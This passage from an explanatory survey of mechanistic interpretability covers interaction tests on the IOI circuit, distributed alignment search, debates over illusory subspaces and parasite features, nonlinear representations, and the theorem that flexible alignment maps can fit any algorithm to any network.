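|---|---|---|
| **A clean** | Y(0, 0) | Y(0, v) |
| **A set to u** | Y(u, 0) | Y(u, v) |

The result, T, has the same form as INT, with A in place of the bypass. It is B's effect after A has changed (the bottom row) minus B's single effect (the top row):

T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

If T is 0, B has the same effect when A is in its new state. Patching one component at a time generally produces neither run in the bottom row, because B recomputes when only A is patched.

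Kadu and colleagues applied the test to the IOI circuit, with S-Inhibition Heads as A and Name Mover Heads as B. They tried 256 combinations of u and v for each pair of heads and prompt. The typical size of T (its root mean square) had a median of 0.00709 logits, or 2.62% of the Name Mover Head's typical effect. T was much larger for some combinations, and its largest value in a run had a median of 17.4% of the typical effect.

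This is reassuring for anyone who wants to reuse these effects, but it doesn't mean that the two groups of heads are independent. The experiment fixes the Name Mover Heads' output, so it excludes the S-Inhibition Heads' influence on where the Name Mover Heads attend and tests only whether the later layers combine the two groups' outputs additively. A cross-interaction would include both that influence and any non-additivity in the later layers.

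In a preregistered replication on 24 new prompts from eight sentence templates, T met both limits set on its size in all eight templates. The plan also included a comparison with early heads that have no known role in the task. For most of those heads, T was too close to the computation's numerical noise to measure properly, so the comparison was unresolved. Because the plan required every criterion to pass, Kadu and colleagues call the whole result exploratory.

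### When can researchers reuse a single effect?

A single effect is a sound measurement of what happens on the tested prompts when one component changes and everything else is left to respond. It can also be a good guide to which components to combine. *Specialist Mediators* (2026) looked for the components responsible for what Pythia models gained from fine-tuning, ranking them by single effects and then patching the top five together. In the smaller model, these five recovered 97% of the gain on MMLU (general knowledge) and 98% on PubMedQA (biomedical questions). The gain on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) needed many more components. In each case, the ranking was used only to choose the components, and the evidence for their combined effect came from patching them together.

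Adding single-component effects together requires more care. Patching the whole group takes one extra run per prompt pair and shows whether the sum is right for that group. Agreement is more convincing if it also holds for smaller subsets, because positive and negative interactions between components can cancel in the total. Even then, agreement within a group is weak evidence about what happens when researchers also remove another group, as the Name Mover Heads and their backups show.

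Researchers need the four-run test to reuse an effect after an upstream component has changed, and the test should span the replacement values they intend to use. A statistical model fitted to single patches is a poor substitute. When Kadu and colleagues used such a model to predict T, the median error was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for always predicting 0. They recommend stating the acceptable size of T in advance and measuring numerical noise by repeating the runs with a different batch size.

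A small effect from one component alone is particularly weak evidence that the component can be ignored. The risk is greatest when researchers claim to have located or removed a behaviour, because the model may produce it by another route once the main components are gone. A simple check, based on Gong and colleagues' method, is to measure the remaining components again after the removal. Their full procedure took six minutes on one GPU with 48 prompts for a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B.

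## Can a direction in activation space be tested as a mediator?

Most of the experiments so far patched attention heads or MLP blocks. These units are convenient because the architecture defines them, but the concepts a model uses may not correspond to them. One neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts, so patching it may affect all of them. A concept can also be spread across many neurons, each of which has little effect on its own.

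Patching a larger group of neurons can't separate two concepts that share the group. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, point out that an ordinary intervention replaces a variable entirely, so it can't isolate a quantity that overlaps with others. A direction is a vector v of length 1 with one weight per neuron, and the dot product v·h measures how far an activation h extends along it. Patching along a direction avoids the overlap problem because it changes v·h and leaves everything perpendicular to v as it was. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

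### Learning a direction

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns directions from a hypothesis about the model's algorithm:

1. Write down a simple algorithm that the model might implement, and choose one of its intermediate variables.
2. Choose a place in the model, such as the residual stream after one layer at one token, and the number of coordinates the variable should occupy.
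3. Run the model on two prompts, the base and the source, and apply a rotation R to both activations.
4. Replace the chosen coordinates of the base activation with those of the source, and keep the other coordinates.
5. Rotate the result back and let the base run continue.
6. Compare the output with the algorithm's answer when its variable takes the source's value. Adjust R by gradient descent so that the two agree more often, leaving the model's own weights fixed.

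With a single coordinate, steps 3 to 5 reduce to

h_new = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v

Testing a direction v is ordinary patching, with the dot product v·h of the direction and the activation h as the mediator. The bypass includes the rest of the same activation as well as the rest of the model.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the model's output matches the algorithm's. An example from Geiger and colleagues shows how it works. A small network receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. Its two neurons compute

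n₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

n₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and it answers "true" if n₁ + n₂ is above 1.8. The hypothesis is that the network stores the first input as a separate variable. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. If the variable changes from 0 to 1, the answer should become "true".

The neuron activations are (−0.34, 0.94) for the base and (0.60, 1.28) for the source. Replacing only the base's first activation with the source's gives (0.60, 0.94), which sums to 1.54, so the network wrongly answers "false". But the activations are the inputs rotated by 20°, so rotating them by −20° recovers the inputs, (0, 1) and (1, 1). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's now gives (1, 1), which rotates back to (0.60, 1.28). These sum to 1.88, and the network answers "true".

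There are 16 possible pairs of base and source. Swapping the rotated coordinate gives the predicted answer for all of them, an IIA of 100%. Swapping the first neuron fails only for the pair above, so its IIA is 94%. A patch that changes nothing would score 75%, so an IIA is hard to interpret without that baseline. If the test contains only pairs for which the swap should change the answer, the baseline is 0%.

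Geiger and colleagues reached 100% IIA on two harder tasks. In one, a small network received two pairs of items and judged whether the items matched in both pairs or in neither. DAS found a separate variable for each pair's comparison. In the other, a fine-tuned language model judged whether one sentence implied another that differed in one word. There, DAS found a combination of two representations, one for each word, that at first looked like a single variable for whether the first word implied the second, as "dog" implies "mammal". A perfect score shows that the swaps work as predicted, but the swapped coordinates may hold the information needed to compute a variable rather than the variable itself.

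The original method also requires researchers to guess how many coordinates a variable needs. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces a version that learns the number along with the rotation.

### Patching an idle direction

Because DAS searches for any direction that gives the right output, it may find one that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies a number x. Its three neurons have the activations (x, 0, x), and its output is

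0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The first neuron varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0. The third copies the input to the output.

If we run the network on 1 and patch from a run on 5 along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, the patch adds 2 to each of the first two neurons. This changes (1, 0, 1) into (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third neuron, which this patch leaves unchanged, would give the same output. The difference between the inputs came from the first neuron, and the influence on the output came from the second. Patching along (1, −1, 0)/√2 would lower the output by 4, so the two effects cancel when we patch both neurons in full. As with groups of heads, the effect of one direction can differ greatly from the effect of the component that contains it.

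Makelov and colleagues then looked for such a direction in GPT-2 small. Their variable for the IOI task was whether the repeated name comes first or second in the opening sentence. S-Inhibition Heads in layers 7 and 8 write this information to the residual stream, and Name Mover Heads read it from layer 9 onwards. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between them, but Wang and colleagues had found that it did not contribute significantly.

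That block has 3,072 neurons at each token. It multiplies their activations by a matrix, W_out, to produce the 768 numbers it adds to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activation space therefore lie in the nullspace of W_out, so changes along them don't affect the block's output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction in the neurons' activation space and another in the residual stream after layer 8. Their test pairs differed only in the order of the names, so a successful swap should make the model predict the repeated name. A 100% fall in the logit difference means that the model no longer favors the right name on average.

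| What they patched at the last token | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All the MLP block's neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of it outside the nullspace | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The part of it that the Name Mover Heads can read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

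Patching the MLP direction removes almost half of the logit difference, although patching the whole block slightly increases it. Removing the direction's nullspace component, which can't influence anything by itself, also eliminates most of the effect. This matches the toy network, where one part of the direction distinguishes the inputs and another part, normally almost inactive, changes the output. The residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect in the equivalent test. Makelov and colleagues call the MLP result an illusion and expect similar directions in almost any MLP block that lies between two components communicating through the residual stream.

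### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend DAS, which several of them helped develop. They argue that a useful direction may well extend into a nullspace, because the natural variation in activations need not avoid it.

Wu and colleagues' main example is the third neuron of the toy network, which Makelov and colleagues regard as the true mediator. Its direction (0, 0, 1) splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which lies in the nullspace of the output weights, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which doesn't. When they patch with the second part alone, the output rises from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the nullspace test would reject this neuron as a mediator.

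However, the figure of 1.8 depends on leaving the second part at its shortened length, whereas Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it to length 1. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the loss even larger, but in this example it gives the full output of 5. It also gives 5 for the misleading direction. A network with one output has only one direction perpendicular to the nullspace, so every direction that affects the output passes the rescaled test. So neither version of the test can identify the true mediator in this network. Makelov and colleagues also acknowledge that the labels are somewhat artificial here, since rotating the neurons' activations can swap the two directions' roles.

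The second disagreement is about the size of the effect in GPT-2. Wu and colleagues count flipping 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything. They note that the logit measure can look large when behaviour barely changes. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, about half of the logit difference is gone but the answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues answer this kind of objection by arguing that several components often share one signal, so a component that removes half of the logit difference matters even if it takes two or three of them to flip the answer.

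Wu and colleagues' own experiments partly support both views. With DAS they obtained an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP block, close to the earlier results. But the IIA was 0% for directions within any single attention head of layer 8, and below 20% for the two most important heads together. One of those two heads, L8H6, had the largest NIE of all heads in the experiments with three-name prompts, so an IIA near zero doesn't show that a component is unimportant. These results also suggest that a single head is too small a unit for this variable.

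Makelov and colleagues reported the same problem for factual recall in GPT-2 XL, where learned MLP directions changed answers such as "Paris" to "Rome". This evidence is weaker because, as Wu and colleagues point out, each direction was fitted to and tested on the same pair of facts, so it may only return the source's answer.

Makelov and colleagues show that patching a direction can have an effect even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. Wu and colleagues show that overlap with a nullspace is not enough reason to dismiss a direction. They also show that this particular MLP direction would not have misled a researcher who relied on IIA, although relying on IIA works only if spurious directions have low IIA scores.

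### Learned directions and sparse autoencoder features

DAS can only test a variable that a researcher has thought of. A sparse autoencoder learns its features from activations alone, so its features can correspond to concepts that nobody had proposed. Mueller and colleagues note that the features of a well-trained autoencoder are usually easier to interpret than neurons, but that the method is correlational. To test a feature as a mediator, a researcher encodes the base and source activations, replaces the feature's base value with its source value, and decodes the result.

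*MIB* compares both kinds of unit by how well the effects of swaps on the output match the predictions of a hypothesised algorithm. DAS did best across the benchmark, and a method that learns which ordinary neurons or residual stream coordinates to swap was a strong second. When the same method chose among sparse autoencoder features instead, it did worse than every other method except the baselines that swap the full vector. Principal components, the directions of greatest variation in the activations, also generally did no better than the ordinary coordinates.

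The comparison gives DAS some advantage, because only DAS learns its units from the hypothesis being tested. The results are still discouraging for sparse autoencoders, since a feature that is easy to interpret can evidently be a poor unit for intervention. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial improvements in the follow-up competition from methods that use nonlinear functions, which raise other problems.

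When a model adds two-digit numbers, it might compute whether to carry a one to the tens column. The benchmark's original methods had particular trouble with this variable. *MIB* found weak evidence for it at best, and expressed hope that more complex feature spaces would do better.

### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that a slightly more flexible map can produce the missing carry-one result without finding a variable that the model uses. They define a parasite feature as a spurious link between a discriminative direction, which separates the inputs into two groups, and a steering direction, which changes the output.

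Their introductory example is the false rule of English grammar that a sentence with a male subject takes "is" and one with a female subject takes "are". If a competent language model is given an extra neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, its behavior doesn't change. But swapping activations along a direction halfway between the gender neuron and the direction that controls verb number can make gender appear to determine the verb. The same can happen in real models without the extra neuron, because they often have directions that separate inputs by features irrelevant to the current task.

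The risk grows when we replace the rotation with a general linear map. The swap then becomes

h_new = h_base + (r·h_source − r·h_base) w

where r is the direction along which we measure the difference between the prompts, and w is the one along which we move the activation. In a rotation, r and w must be the same. A general invertible map only requires r·w = 1.

Suppose the first coordinate of an activation records gender, and the model chooses "is" when the second is negative and "are" when it is positive. "The man" gives (−1, −2) and "the woman" gives (1, −2), so the model correctly chooses "is" for both. A patch from the woman into the man that measures the difference along r = (1, 0) and moves the activation along w = (1, 2) adds 2 × (1, 2). This gives (1, 2), and the model switches to "are". A rotation measures and moves along the same direction, and it raises the second coordinate most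 when that direction is at 45° to both axes. It then adds only (1, 1), which gives (0, −1), so the model still chooses "is". A rotation could also switch the model to "are" if the genders were more than 4 apart in the first coordinate.

Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists under fairly mild conditions. The groups must be far enough apart, relative to their spread, that a single scaling factor pushes every swap between groups, but no swap within a group, across the output threshold. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions, so the problem can also affect standard DAS.

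The experiments used a rotation followed by a linear map on only the first two coordinates, and then swapped the first coordinate. The agreement study trained this map in the residual stream of Pythia-1B at the subject's last token, using 400 pairs of sentences, and tested it on 50 new pairs. The score was the increase in the log odds of the intended verb form after a swap. The map had strong effects across layers, stronger than those of a rotation alone. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best layer scored 2.83 with the new map and 2.03 with a rotation, which multiply the odds by about 17 and 8. In GPT-2 medium, the rotation did just as well (2.53, compared with 2.46 for the new map).

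This case should not fool a careful researcher, because the unpatched model doesn't follow the false rule. The training also required the verb to stay unchanged after swaps between two subjects of the same gender, whereas the false rule would require "are" for every woman. The study does show how easily a search can connect two unrelated directions.

The addition study is more worrying because Llama-3.1-8B can do the task, answering over 99% of the problems correctly. In one example, the base is 27 + 64 = 91, which requires a carry, and the source is 18 + 11 = 29, which doesn't. Removing the carry from the base should change its answer to 81. Sutter and colleagues trained the map on 34,400 pairs and tested it on 1,000 others, patching the residual stream at the last token. Rotations had failed to align the carry, but with the new map at least 96.6% of the swaps worked in layer 20.

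### Controls for spurious directions

Testing on new prompts is necessary but will not detect these errors. The addition map passed such a test, and so did Makelov and colleagues' MLP direction, on prompts with new names, places, objects and sentence templates.

A more revealing control is to run the same search for a hypothesis that is almost certainly false. Sutter and colleagues trained maps to make the carry variable change the answer by each number from 1 to 9, instead of by 10. Every map succeeded on at least 96.6% of swaps. No sensible method of addition changes the answer by 3 when the ones column overflows, so the success with 10 is weak evidence of how Llama adds. In a similar test, they made the topic of a review (food or entertainment) control whether the model called it positive or negative, even though that should depend on the adjectives. Swaps between topics made the intended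 label about 37 times more likely relative to the other.

Another way to test the search for a direction is to run it on a component with random weights, which has learned nothing. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP block's weights with random matrices, they found a direction with an even stronger effect than the original. The original direction's effect therefore needn't depend on anything the block had learned.

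Researchers can also check whether the way activations naturally differ between inputs is what changes the output. Sutter and colleagues moved activations to points across the two-dimensional plane their map had learned and recorded the model's response at each. For subject–verb agreement, singular and plural prompts already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. For the carry variable, prompts with and without a carry differed along one diagonal but the answer changed along the other, so that difference was not what changed the answer.

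If the model needs a direction, removing it should reduce accuracy. Removing the two dimensions found using the carry map reduced accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. Sutter and colleagues call this strong evidence but not proof, because other components may compensate.

Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, since every earlier contribution at that token must pass through it. This reduces the risk of the problem they found in the MLP block, but Sutter and colleagues still found parasite features in the residual stream. Grant and colleagues' measure of divergence from natural activations may miss these features, because a steering direction can be active on ordinary prompts, so the patched activation may resemble one that the model produces for other inputs.

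The best evidence that a direction is a mediator comes from tracing it without using the swap results. For IOI, Makelov and colleagues calculated which direction in the residual stream most strongly shifts the Name Mover Heads' attention between the two names. Its cosine similarity to the direction DAS learned was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 typically for two random directions. They also found that the S-Inhibition Heads write to the learned direction. It therefore connects the heads that produce the signal to the heads that use it, which nobody has shown for the carry direction in Llama. That failure counts against the direction but not the hypothesis, because the model may represent the carry in a form that no linear map can isolate.

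## What if the model encodes a concept nonlinearly?

Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly, yet nobody has identified a direction that it uses for the carry. One possible reason is that the model doesn't encode the carry as a direction.

A nonlinear code concerns the form of the mediator's value. It is separate from the nonlinear computation behind the interaction term, which happens after the mediator, when later layers combine its value with other information. Either can occur without the other, since a model could store a concept along a straight line and process it in a very nonlinear way, or store it on a curve and read it with a simple rule.

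The definition of an indirect effect, Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')), applies whether the model encodes a concept linearly or nonlinearly. M can be a yes-or-no value, a number, an angle or a whole vector, as long as the analyst can set it to its counterfactual value without changing the rest of the activation. The usual search methods are less flexible. Distributed alignment search (DAS) only rotates the axes, so it can isolate a concept only if the concept has a flat subspace to itself, such as a line or a plane. According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks do encode information in such subspaces.

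### Codes that one direction misses

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, cite several codes that don't fit on a single line. In work by Joshua Engels and colleagues, for instance, language models place the days of the week on a circle. Here is an idealised version, with a circle of radius 1 and seven evenly spaced days:

| Day | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
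|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

Suppose we try to change Wednesday to Monday by replacing only its first coordinate with Monday's. The result is (1.00, 0.97), which is 1.40 from the centre and well outside the circle. The nearest day is Tuesday, which was in neither prompt. Patching Thursday's first coordinate into Monday gives (−0.90, 0), which is inside the circle and equally close to Thursday and Friday.

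In general, if the base is at angle α and the source at angle β, the patched point is (cos β, sin α). Its squared distance from the centre is

cos²β + sin²α = 1 + sin²α − sin²β

This equals 1 only if sin²α = sin²β. For two different days, that happens only with mirror-image pairs such as Thursday and Friday, which have the same first coordinate, so the swap changes nothing. Swapping the first coordinate between different days therefore either moves the point off the circle or has no effect.

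Swapping both coordinates solves the problem, and DAS can do this if the researcher allows two coordinates for the variable. The circle is a multidimensional mediator, but it still fits the linear representation hypothesis as Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn defend it. They take the hypothesis to be that features add and scale like vectors, and they allow a feature to have several dimensions.

A flat subspace stops being enough when a second concept shares the plane. Suppose that the distance from the centre encodes how certain the model is about the day. Swapping both coordinates would then change the day and the certainty together. To change only the day, we can describe each point by its distance r from the centre and its angle θ, and swap the angle:

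h_new = r_base · (cos θ_source, sin θ_source)

No rotation of the axes can turn this into a swap of coordinates, because the amount by which each coordinate changes depends on r.

Róbert Csordás and colleagues found a code of this type in small recurrent networks that they trained to repeat sequences of symbols. Each symbol is represented by a vector whose direction encodes the symbol and whose length encodes its position by order of magnitude. Suppose, for example, that the vector has length 1 for the first position and 0.1 for the second. The sequence AA then has a coordinate of 1.1 along A's direction, while AB has 1 along A's direction and 0.1 along B's. Changing AA to AB means moving only 0.1 from A's direction to B's. Replacing the whole coordinate along A's direction could change the first symbol too.

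It is less clear whether large language models use such codes. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) list studies that used linear maps to locate variables in tasks including arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and syntax, and say they know of no pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable nonlinearly. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues point to growing evidence of nonlinear encoding, such as the finding that language models represent numbers on a helix. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since a circle or a helix is curved but lies in a flat subspace of a few dimensions.

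### Mediators that span several layers

A concept may also be spread across several locations. The definition allows M to include activations in several layers, but the analyst then has to replace all of them in the same run. Otherwise the model recomputes the later activations from their inputs, which may include information that bypassed the earlier patch.

Geiger and colleagues describe a harder case. A circuit receives four inputs, each 0 or 1, and performs the matching task from the DAS experiments, answering "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. The natural algorithm checks each pair, stores the two results and then compares them. The circuit instead computes D₁, which records whether the first pair matches, and D₂, the final answer, which it calculates directly from all four inputs. It then copies D₂ to the output.

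No part of this circuit stores whether the last two inputs match, but we can infer it from D₁ and D₂, which are equal exactly when those inputs match. We also can't change the result of the first check just by overwriting D₁, because D₂ isn't computed from it. To make the circuit behave as if the first two inputs differed, we must also replace the rule for D₂ with one that answers "yes" when the last two inputs differ. Unlike ordinary patching, which changes only a value, this intervention changes how the circuit computes D₂.

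Geiger and colleagues acknowledge a strong intuition that this circuit doesn't really implement the natural algorithm, even though a suitable set of interventions makes the two correspond perfectly. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that a perfect correspondence under interventions doesn't show where the network represents each variable. To establish that, a researcher has to assign each variable its own block of activations, with no overlap between blocks.

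### Any algorithm fits any network

If a rotation is too restrictive, the obvious remedy is to allow other maps. An alignment map φ is an invertible function that re-expresses an activation in new coordinates. A swap then takes the form

h_new = φ⁻¹(φ(h_base), with the chosen coordinates taken from φ(h_source))

In DAS, φ is a rotation. In the example with the day and the certainty, φ converts the plane to polar coordinates. Sutter and colleagues proved that if φ can be any invertible function, then under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs it. For each layer, some φ makes every swap change the network's output exactly as it changes the algorithm's, which gives an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%.

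The assumptions are:

- **The inputs are countable**, meaning that we could put them in a numbered list. This holds for text, because there are finitely many tokens and every prompt has a finite length.
- **Different inputs produce different activations in every layer**, so no layer loses information about the input. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random initial weights satisfies this with probability 1, if its arithmetic has unlimited precision.
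- **Every answer is reachable from every layer.** For each possible output, some activation in the layer makes the network prefer it to all others. This can fail in theory when the vocabulary is large compared with the activation vector, but earlier work suggests that language models can produce all their outputs in practice.
- **The algorithm fits inside the network.** The network has a coordinate for each of the algorithm's variables, in an order that respects which variable depends on which, and every layer has at least one coordinate to spare.
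- **The network solves the task**, so its normal outputs already agree with the algorithm's.

The proof builds the maps one layer at a time:

1. Give each activation that occurs in the layer a new set of coordinates, chosen so that any single coordinate is enough to identify the activation. This is possible because the activations are countable and the real numbers are not, so there are always enough labels.
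2. Assign one coordinate to the variable and leave another untouched. After a swap, the first identifies the source and the second still identifies the base. If these are different activations, their combination never occurs without patching.
3. Because the combination is new, the map can send it to any activation that is not already in use. Work out what the algorithm would answer after this swap, and choose an unused activation from which the network gives that answer. The third assumption guarantees at least one such activation, and since small changes don't alter the answer, there are uncountably many more nearby.

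For example, suppose a layer has two coordinates, and the map pairs the activations for inputs p and q with the labels (1, 1) and (2, 2). Patching the first coordinate from q into p gives (2, 1). If the algorithm predicts "yes", the map pairs (2, 1) with an activation that makes the network answer "yes". To fit a rival algorithm that predicts "no", only the activation paired with (2, 1) has to change. The map works as a lookup table that already contains the algorithm's answers, and the network only has to be able to produce them.

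Geiger and colleagues compare the theorem to an old argument in the philosophy of mind. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if implementing a computation only requires some mapping from physical states to computational ones, almost anything implements almost any computation. Philosophers such as David Chalmers replied that the mapping must also preserve causal relations between parts. The theorem strengthens the original argument because it applies even when the mapping preserves these relations.

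The proof shows only that the maps exist. They need not be smooth, and a training procedure may not be able to learn them from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as a form of extreme overfitting.

### Learning the maps in practice

To find out what training can achieve, Sutter and colleagues compared three classes of map. The simplest leaves the activation as it is and searches for the best neurons to swap. The second is the class that DAS normally uses, which amounts to rotations. The third is a reversible residual network, or RevNet. Each of its layers splits the coordinates into two halves, u and v, and computes

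u' = u + F(v)

v' = v + G(u')

where F and G are small neural networks. Subtracting G(u') from v' recovers v, and subtracting F(v) from u' then recovers u, so the map is invertible however complicated F and G are. Adding layers makes it more flexible.

The first task was hierarchical equality, a version of the matching task above in which each item is a list of four numbers. A network with three layers of 16 neurons learned it to over 99% accuracy. When the algorithm stored the results of both checks, a ten-layer RevNet gave a close to perfect IIA in every layer. Rotations gave a much lower IIA in the third layer than in the first two, from which a researcher might conclude that the two variables are present early on and then disappear. Even in networks with random weights, the most flexible RevNets reached an IIA of over 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

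The exception was an algorithm that copies the first item and leaves all the comparisons to the final step. Its IIA stayed around 50% with every class of map. Sutter and colleagues found no two inputs with the same activations among the 1.28 million they checked, so lost information was probably not the cause. The RevNet fitted 1,000 training examples with an IIA of over 99%, but it couldn't exceed 55% on the full training set of 1.28 million. The map that the theorem guarantees was apparently too complex for the RevNet to learn.

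A further experiment had a known answer. The task was to decide whether

(P and Q) or (Q and R)

is true, where P, Q and R each state that two items are equal. One algorithm computes "P and Q" and "Q and R", then combines them with "or". The other computes Q and "P or R", then combines them with "and". Sutter and colleagues trained one network to encode the first algorithm's variables in its second layer, and another to encode the second algorithm's. They then tested both algorithms on each network. The table gives approximate IIAs for that layer.

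| Algorithm built into the network | Map | IIA, first algorithm | IIA, second algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Rotation | 100% | 75% |
| First | RevNet | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Second | Rotation | 65% | 100% |
| Second | RevNet | 100% | 100% |

Rotations identified the right algorithm both times, but the RevNet could not distinguish between the algorithms. The comparison somewhat favours rotations because training placed the variables in particular neurons, where a rotation can find them most easily. It still shows that a perfect score with a flexible map is weak evidence about which algorithm a network uses.

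### Language models that cannot do the task

The language model experiments used the IOI task and four Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm uses one yes-or-no variable to record whether the repeated name was introduced first or second, then answers with the other name. Sutter and colleagues trained each map on a million swaps in the model's middle layer. Each swap replaced half of the coordinates, which is a lot for a single yes-or-no value.

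With the RevNet, the IIA reached 100% in randomly initialised models of all four sizes, even though these models had learned nothing about names or sentences. The two smallest models never learned the task even after full training. The RevNet could still make the algorithm fit them, though less well than it fitted their untrained versions. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the activations of small models become concentrated in a few directions late in training, which makes the information harder for the map to extract.

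The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it does not cover these results. They probably occur because IIA measures accuracy only on patched runs. In those runs, the map can set the activation that the later layers receive, so it can supply the answer even if the model would have got the unpatched prompt wrong.

The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer RevNet gave nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. A four-layer RevNet did almost as well but dipped at step 1,000. RevNets with one or two layers reached 100% only as training went on, and rotations came close to 100% only in the fully trained model. The search can therefore detect that training allows simpler maps to work.

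Failed searches are also hard to interpret. When Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on five versions of the model trained from different random seeds, they found no good map for one version that had learned the task. They suspect the problem was in how the map was trained. In some runs, the IIA stayed low for thousands of steps and suddenly jumped, so a search that stops early can miss a match that a longer one would find.

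### Restricting the map or penalising its complexity

One reply is to allow only simple maps, which avoids the theorem because a rotation can't send each combination of labels to an arbitrary activation. Geiger and colleagues note a reason to prefer linear maps in particular, which is that later parts of the system can probably also read information easily if a linear map can decode it.

However, choosing a class of maps means assuming something about how the model encodes information, which is often what the researcher hopes to discover. Allowing only rotations would rule out the code in Csordás and colleagues' recurrent networks before the search began. The restriction also doesn't exclude every false match, since the parasite features in Llama's addition came from a linear map. Neuroscientists who map brain activity onto computational models also disagree about this, with some finding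 linear maps too permissive and others too restrictive.

A class of maps can be nonlinear and still narrow. If a researcher proposes that the model represents the days of the week on a circle, the polar map has almost nothing left to fit once the plane and centre are known. The proposal also makes the demanding prediction that rotating any day's activation by a seventh of a circle should move the model's answer forward by one day. A map restricted to a specific shape therefore has much less capacity to act as a lookup table than a general RevNet.

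Another option is to allow complex maps but penalise their complexity. Researchers had a similar debate about probes, which are classifiers trained to read a variable from a model's activations. A powerful probe may learn to compute the variable on its own, so a high score doesn't show that the model uses the variable. Proposed solutions included measuring how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels, plotting accuracy against complexity, and penalising probes with longer descriptions. According to Sutter and colleagues, the debate was never settled.

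Penalising complexity would exclude the map in the proof, which is a lookup table that has to grow with the number of inputs. But if two more RevNet layers raise the IIA from 90% to 97%, no principle determines whether the gain justifies the added complexity. The measure of complexity also depends on the building blocks. Converting to polar coordinates takes one line to write as a formula, but a RevNet may need several layers to approximate it.

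Researchers who drop the assumption of linearity have no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity, a problem Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. They suspect that the IOI results favour linear codes, because the IIA of rotations rose along with the model's accuracy, but say they can't justify this formally. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so even rotations may partly learn the task. Sutter and colleagues advise deciding case by case, and using linear maps where there is independent reason to expect a linear code.

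### Untrained networks as a control

We can test whether a class of maps is too powerful by running the same search on an untrained copy of the network. On the IOI task, the eight-layer RevNet fails this test because it reaches nearly perfect IIA whether or not the network has been trained. Rotations pass because they get close to 100% only after the network has learned the task.

The control doesn't depend on the theorem's assumptions or require an agreed measure of complexity. But passing it doesn't prove that the model uses what the search finds, because training gives a network many regular structures that it doesn't use for the task in question. A search can link two of them, as it did with the parasite features in Llama's addition, and an untrained copy may well lack both. The comparison can also give the opposite of the expected result. In the two smallest Pythia models, IIA was higher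 before training than after it.

### Does the match extend to new inputs?

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and even grant that a network implements every algorithm that some map can match to it. They think such a map gives a researcher real control over the network, at least in principle. But in their view, not every such implementation explains what the network does. A good explanation should predict behaviour on inputs nobody has tried, and perhaps behaviour after further training.

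Their example is a child who has learned the matching task with shapes and faces. If the child compares each pair and then compares the results, the same method should work when arrows replace the faces. Likewise, if a network uses the algorithm, the same map should give the right value of the variable for arrows. The map in the proof is a lookup table with no entry for arrows, so this requirement excludes it.

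Geiger and colleagues also say that Sutter and colleagues found the required interventions strikingly hard to identify and couldn't learn them even with reversible networks. This is true mainly for the algorithm that copies the first item. For most of the others, reversible networks learned maps that worked well on new examples, so we can't justify requiring generalisation by assuming that spurious maps are hard to learn.

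The results depend heavily on how new the test inputs are. In the main IOI experiment, the training and test data shared names but no sentences, and the untrained models still reached 100%. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, they found no map that worked for the untrained 410-million-parameter model, so its earlier maps had evidently depended on particular names. For the trained version, the RevNet still reached 100%, and rotations did reasonably well.

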